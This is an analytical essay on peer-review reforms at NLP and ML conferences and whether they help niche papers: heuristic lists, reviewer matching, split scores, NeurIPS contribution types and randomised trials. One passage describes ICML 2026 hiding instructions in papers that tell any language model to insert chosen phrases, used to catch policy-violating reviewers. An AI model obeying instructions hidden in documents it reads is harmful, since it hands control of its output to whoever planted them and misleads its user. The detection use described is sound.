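Since at least 2020, conferences have been changing their rules partly to protect unusual work from hasty reviews. They have told reviewers which objections to avoid, matched papers to reviewers differently, split up the scores and written separate criteria for different kinds of paper. If reviewers' habits cause unfair rejections, some of these changes should have helped niche authors. But conferences usually change several rules at once and apply them to every paper, which makes it hard to tell what effect any one change had.

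### A list of bad objections

The chairs of EMNLP 2020 gave reviewers a list of eight heuristics to avoid. Rogers and colleagues listed fourteen for ACL 2023, and ACL Rolling Review now lists sixteen. The two newest are about demanding comparisons with closed models and copying a paper's stated limitations into the list of weaknesses.

*ACL'23 Peer Review Policies* (Rogers, Boyd-Graber and Okazaki, 2023) already warned reviewers, in almost the same words as the current guidelines, against objecting that a paper misses the state of the art or that its topic is too niche. ACL Rolling Review has since tightened the entry on extra experiments, so that reviewers must justify any comparison they consider essential. Under the current guidelines, reviewers should also look for poorly tuned baselines, so they can still raise the kind of objection that would have exposed the false progress in metric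 learning.

There is little evidence that the list EMNLP published in 2020 changed what reviewers do. LazyReview's figures imply nearly two hasty passages per review in 2022. At ACL 2023 the chairs asked even experienced reviewers to read the policies, and reviewers' use of heuristics was still the most common complaint. Reviews may have been even worse before 2020, but nobody seems to have counted the hasty passages in them.

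Some reviewers never read such guidance. In a survey after ACL 2023, 13.4% of the reviewers who replied said they would probably never have time for training in any format. Only about one reviewer in nine answered the survey, and people who skip training probably also skip surveys, so the true share could be higher.

Comments on a particular review may work better than general advice. Kim and colleagues describe a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, in which some reviewers received automated feedback on their drafts. Of those who received it, 27% revised their reviews. Judges who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative, but a more informative review can still recommend rejection.

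### Complaints and penalties

Since October 2024, authors at ACL Rolling Review have been able to report a review that relies on one of the listed heuristics. The area chair decides whether the complaint is fair and takes it into account in the meta-review. ACL 2023 had tried a similar system, and area chairs recorded a response on at least 31% of the submissions with complaints. Other area chairs may have acted without recording it, but some authors said that area chairs had not handled their complaints properly.

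Conferences have also started to punish bad reviewers by rejecting their papers. In 2025, CVPR did this to 19 papers that it would otherwise have accepted. Under ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025), "highly irresponsible" reviewers could not take their papers to EMNLP that year or submit to the next round of reviewing. EMNLP (2025) defended rejecting such papers but conceded that the policy could have been worded more clearly. Under ACL Rolling Review's *Incentives 2026*, reviewers who miss the deadline and do not respond also lose access to the reviews of their own papers.

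These penalties cover late reviews, extremely short ones, rudeness and misuse of language models, but not a polite, punctual review that rejects the phone program for falling short of the state of the art. They might even encourage such reviews, because a reviewer who is afraid of writing too little can easily add a request for another experiment.

Language model use is also much easier to catch than an unfair demand. ICML 2026 hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers who had to work without language models. The instructions directed any model given the file to include two randomly chosen phrases in its output. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers because of violations by 398 reviewers. Hidden phrases can't show whether a missing baseline matters to a paper's claims, because someone has to read the paper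 to judge that.

### A quota for short papers

For short papers, ACL 2023 went further than advising reviewers. Short papers had done worse than long ones for years, and the organisers believed this was partly because reviewers expected too much of them. They warned reviewers about the problem, defined soundness separately for short papers, and asked senior area chairs to consider short papers separately, with their own acceptance targets.

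The main conference still accepted 23.5% of long papers and 16.5% of short ones, a gap of seven percentage points. The gap was about eight points at the three conferences that Rogers and Augenstein examined in 2020. Rogers and colleagues thought the main cause was that reviewers kept giving short papers lower scores.

This counts against the prediction that separate quotas would make a visible difference where advice did not. But Rogers and colleagues do not say what the targets for short papers were. A quota can equalise acceptance rates only if the targets are equal and the chairs are willing to accept low-scoring papers to meet them. Short papers may also be weaker on average, in which case equal rates would be unfair to people who submit long ones.

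### Matching reviewers to papers at ACL 2023

Reviewers who like a type of work may take it seriously without being told to. Most large NLP conferences assign papers by comparing them with each reviewer's past publications. This works poorly if the publication record is wrong, and only about three-quarters of the reviewers at ACL 2023 confirmed that theirs was accurate. Even an accurate record may not show which types of work a reviewer likes, since someone who has published on Estonian may have no interest in datasets.

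Rogers and colleagues therefore asked authors to choose keywords for their subject, one or more contribution types, and any languages other than English that they studied. Reviewers filled in a similar form about what they wanted to review. Software then searched for the set of assignments whose matches had the highest total value. It gave more weight to matches across subject, contribution type and language than to several keyword matches within the subject. For the collection of Estonian parish records, it would have ranked a reviewer who knew Estonian and wanted to read about datasets above one who matched three of the paper's keywords but nothing else.

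The software fell back on publication records for only about 1% of assignments. Reviewers matched the paper's area in 83% of reviews and a contribution type in 85%. For papers on languages other than English, only 41% of reviews came from someone who matched the language, area and contribution type.

Area chairs could also see the reasons for each match, with a warning if the paper's contribution type or language was not among the reviewer's interests. An area chair who read a lukewarm review of a replication could then check whether the reviewer was interested in replications.

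Nearly every rare type of contribution had an acceptance rate at or above the average. ACL accepted 49.5% of dataset papers outside the track for resources and evaluation and 48.4% of those inside it, so the result for datasets does not seem to come from a dedicated track attracting interested reviewers.

Even so, the matching may not be the cause. All direct submissions went through it, so there was no control group to show how replications would have done under the old system. The organisers also changed the scores, the list of heuristics and the complaints procedure that year. Researchers' tastes may have changed as well. Rogers and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the efficiency papers' success came from matching and how much from growing interest in more efficient models.

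Comparing matched and unmatched reviews within ACL 2023 provides only limited evidence. About 77% of reviewers who matched a paper's contribution type edited their review or joined the discussion, compared with 74% of those who did not match. Reviewers who knew the language a paper studied gave it a soundness score of 3 or more about 11 percentage points more often than those who did not. But the matches were not random. The software would have found a Chinese speaker more easily than a Yoruba speaker, so the gap in soundness scores may partly reflect differences between papers on Chinese and papers on Yoruba.

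A proper test would have used the old method to assign a random share of the papers, for example a tenth. Authors in that group might have felt cheated, although nobody knew then or knows now whether they would have lost anything.

### Separate scores for soundness and excitement

ACL 2023 also replaced the overall recommendation with two scores. Soundness, on a five-point scale, measured whether a paper stated its claims clearly and supported them. Excitement, on a nine-point scale, covered novelty, significance and how interesting the work might be to others, and was meant for choosing which sound papers reached the main conference. Reviewers who found a topic such as parish records dull could give the paper a low excitement score without inventing a flaw.

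The organisers also hoped that reviewers would agree more about soundness, because the question was more specific. Rogers and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa. Alpha was 0.318 for soundness and 0.311 for excitement, compared with 0.318 for the single overall score at EMNLP 2022 and 0.348 for the one at EACL 2023, so the new scores were no more consistent than the old one.

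They drew some encouragement from the accepted papers. With scores sorted into favourable and unfavourable, all three reviewers agreed on soundness for 77% of these papers, but on excitement for only 37%. However, accepted papers rarely have bad soundness scores, and if nine scores in ten are favourable, three reviewers scoring at random will all agree about 73% of the time. Alpha, which corrects for this, was 0.03 for the soundness of accepted papers, barely different from chance. Among rejected papers, all three reviewers agreed more often on excitement (50%) than on soundness (37%).

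The next question is whether the two scores did different jobs. Rogers and colleagues estimated how the odds of acceptance changed when a paper's average score rose by one point. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 67% chance is odds of 2.)

| One more point of | Odds of Findings over rejection | Odds of main conference over rejection |
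|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 2.03 times as high | 2.14 times as high |
| Excitement | 1.84 times as high | 1.03 times as high |

The model may understate how much excitement scores affected whether a paper reached the main conference, the one thing they were supposed to decide. It found almost no effect, but it also included the recommendations of the area chair and senior area chair, who had seen the scores. If a senior area chair picked papers for the main conference purely by excitement, the chair's recommendations would already reflect the scores, so the scores' separate effect would look like zero even though they had determined the choice.

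Something like this probably happened. In the model, one step up in the senior area chair's recommendation multiplied the odds of the main conference by nearly two trillion, so the recommendation almost completely determined the decision. The figure of 1.03 is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.45 to 2.3. Average excitement was higher for main-conference papers than for Findings papers, and lowest for rejected ones. Measuring the effect of the scores would require a model that leaves out the recommendations.

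Scoring soundness and excitement separately may not have fully protected sound but dull papers. The two scores had a correlation of 0.68, partly because unsound work is rarely exciting, but reviewers may also have given lower soundness scores to papers that bored them. ACL Rolling Review now tells reviewers to revise any review that gives a low soundness score without identifying a major fault.

In February 2025 it also added an overall score beside the other two, although Rogers and Augenstein had wanted conferences to drop overall scores. The instructions for the new score make allowances for niche work. Reviewers can recommend a paper for the main conference even if it does not excite them, for example because it offers a good dataset for a language that has none, but they might not do so in practice.

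### Contribution types at NeurIPS 2026

For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS asked authors submitting to its main track to choose one of five contribution types. NeurIPS (2026) expected most to choose "general". The others are theory, use-inspired work (which serves a specific real-world need), concept and feasibility (a bold idea too big to test fully in one paper) and negative results. Neither authors nor reviewers can change the type after submission.

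Two of the types directly address the complaint about benchmarks. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a theory paper needs no experiments and that any new algorithm in it need not outperform the best applied methods. It tells reviewers of use-inspired papers to expect datasets outside the common benchmarks and to welcome them if they suit the purpose.

The paper on honey yields could benefit from this. Its authors could test their program on beekeepers' own records, and reviewers should not object that nobody else uses them. They would still need to compare it with a basic machine-learning method and with whatever beekeepers commonly use, such as a rule of thumb based on the weather. That is sensible, because a neural network that predicts less accurately than the rule of thumb would not help a beekeeper. The authors would also have to explain why their choices worked, so that researchers with no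 interest in bees could learn something. One example NeurIPS gives is a paper on estimating forest height, which used familiar models but analysed what made the problem special and designed a new loss function for it.

The types help other niche papers less. None covers work on a neglected language or with an unfashionable method, so the Yoruba classifier would probably count as general. All five types also share one review form. Rogers and Augenstein wanted separate forms and quotas, but NeurIPS has so far provided only separate instructions in the main track. Datasets and position papers, however, have their own tracks and forms.

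### The high bar for negative results

NeurIPS holds negative results and bold concepts to a high standard of significance and originality. A negative result should contradict a popular belief and change how researchers approach an important question. Under the guidelines, a result about "something few people would need or want is not significant".

Conferences have good reason to set some bar for negative results, because most things that researchers try do not work and no conference could publish all of them. NeurIPS asks researchers to explain why an experiment failed as well as report that it did, which seems fair for any subject.

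But the other conditions favour popular subjects. Suppose a researcher shows that training on modern Estonian does not help a program to modernise the spelling in old parish records, and explains why. The result could save a dozen historians a year of work. Still, few people need such a program, and there can hardly be a popular belief about whether this training helps. A reviewer could follow the instructions exactly and reject the paper for being niche. ACL Rolling Review, by contrast, lists that objection among the heuristics to avoid.

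The researcher might get around this by using the records to test a common belief, such as that larger language models perform better. If larger models became steadily worse at old spellings, the finding would surprise even people who have never seen a parish record. This approach would help only those niche papers whose results also matter outside their niche.

Choosing another paper type might also help. The instructions for general papers mention no special bar, and they allow new insights from evaluating existing methods. An author with a modest negative result may do better by submitting it as a general paper, and if many authors do that, the papers labelled as negative results will be unusually ambitious. The two examples NeurIPS gives of negative-results papers are already this ambitious. One changed how researchers think about why neural networks work on new data, and the other proved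 that several definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once.

NeurIPS wants bold concepts to have the potential to change paradigms or practice, but a new idea for historical spelling could transform its own field and still seem minor to a reviewer who works on language models.

It is too early to say how well any of this worked. By early December 2026, more than two months after its decisions were due, NeurIPS does not seem to have published acceptance rates by type or a chairs' report like the one for 2025. Such rates would need careful reading anyway, because authors chose their own types and there are no figures from earlier years for comparison.

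### Publishing acceptance rates by area

Xu and colleagues want every conference to publish acceptance rates by research area and reviewer score. ICLR could start immediately, because its scores and decisions are already public. Publishing the rates would not directly change any decision, but chairs would have to explain why papers with the same score were accepted much more often in one area than in another.

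One objection is that authors would use the figures to choose a label for their paper. If papers on large language models have the best chances, someone with a borderline paper on another subject will find a reason to label it as one. Xu and colleagues reply that authors already do this, though they do not measure how often, and that publishing the figures would at least make the incentives visible.

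Relabelling could also distort the published acceptance rates. Suppose that two areas each have 300 papers with an average score of 5, and that a conference accepts 40% of them in the first area and 20% in the second. The next year, authors label 100 of the second area's papers as belonging to the first, but the chairs recognise these papers and still accept only 20% of them. The first area's rate falls to 35% and the second's stays at 20%. The published gap has shrunk by a quarter, although no paper's chances have changed. Sorting papers by their titles and abstracts, as Xu and colleagues did for ICLR, would make relabelling harder, but authors can rewrite abstracts too.

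The figures would be more useful for popular areas than for rare ones, because a subject with two papers a year would be counted as part of a larger category. Like the ICLR study, they would also miss any dislike already reflected in the scores.

Xu and colleagues also recommend a method that they say ICML adopted for 2026. Authors with several submissions rank their own papers, and the conference adjusts the scores to fit the ranking. If an author ranks a niche paper with an average of 4 above a mainstream one with an average of 5, the smallest adjustment that fits gives both papers 4.5. This lets authors vouch for unusual work, though doing so can lower the scores of their other papers. A doctoral student with a single paper doesn't benefit, because there is no other paper to rank it against.

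### How ICML tested a rule

Conferences could test most of the reforms above using the design of the ICML 2026 trial of two policies on language models, though that trial did not concern niche papers.

Authors could insist on the stricter policy or accept either. Kim and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either, moved a random tenth to the stricter policy, and left the rest under the looser one. Because the selection was random, the two groups should have been otherwise alike. Their acceptance rates differed by half a percentage point, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. The choice of policy is therefore very unlikely to have changed the overall acceptance rate by more than three points.

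Kim and colleagues also randomised 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either policy. 940 papers received at least one review from each group, so they could compare scores for the same paper. The average difference was 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071. A test of that size would probably detect a shift of a tenth of a point.

A conference could use the same design to study demands for benchmark results. Half of the reviewers would get the usual form, and the other half would get one that asks them to name the claim a comparison could disprove before they request it. If the second group made fewer such requests and gave niche papers higher scores, while scores for mainstream papers stayed the same, the shortcut had been lowering niche papers' scores. If the requests became rarer but the scores did not change, the requests probably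 had not caused the low scores.

Effects on acceptance are harder to detect. With 1,000 niche papers under each rule, a conference would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five to six percentage points. Rare types of contribution would take longer to study. A conference would need about 185 replications to find out whether better matching raises their acceptance rate from 46% to 66%, and ACL 2023 had only 80.
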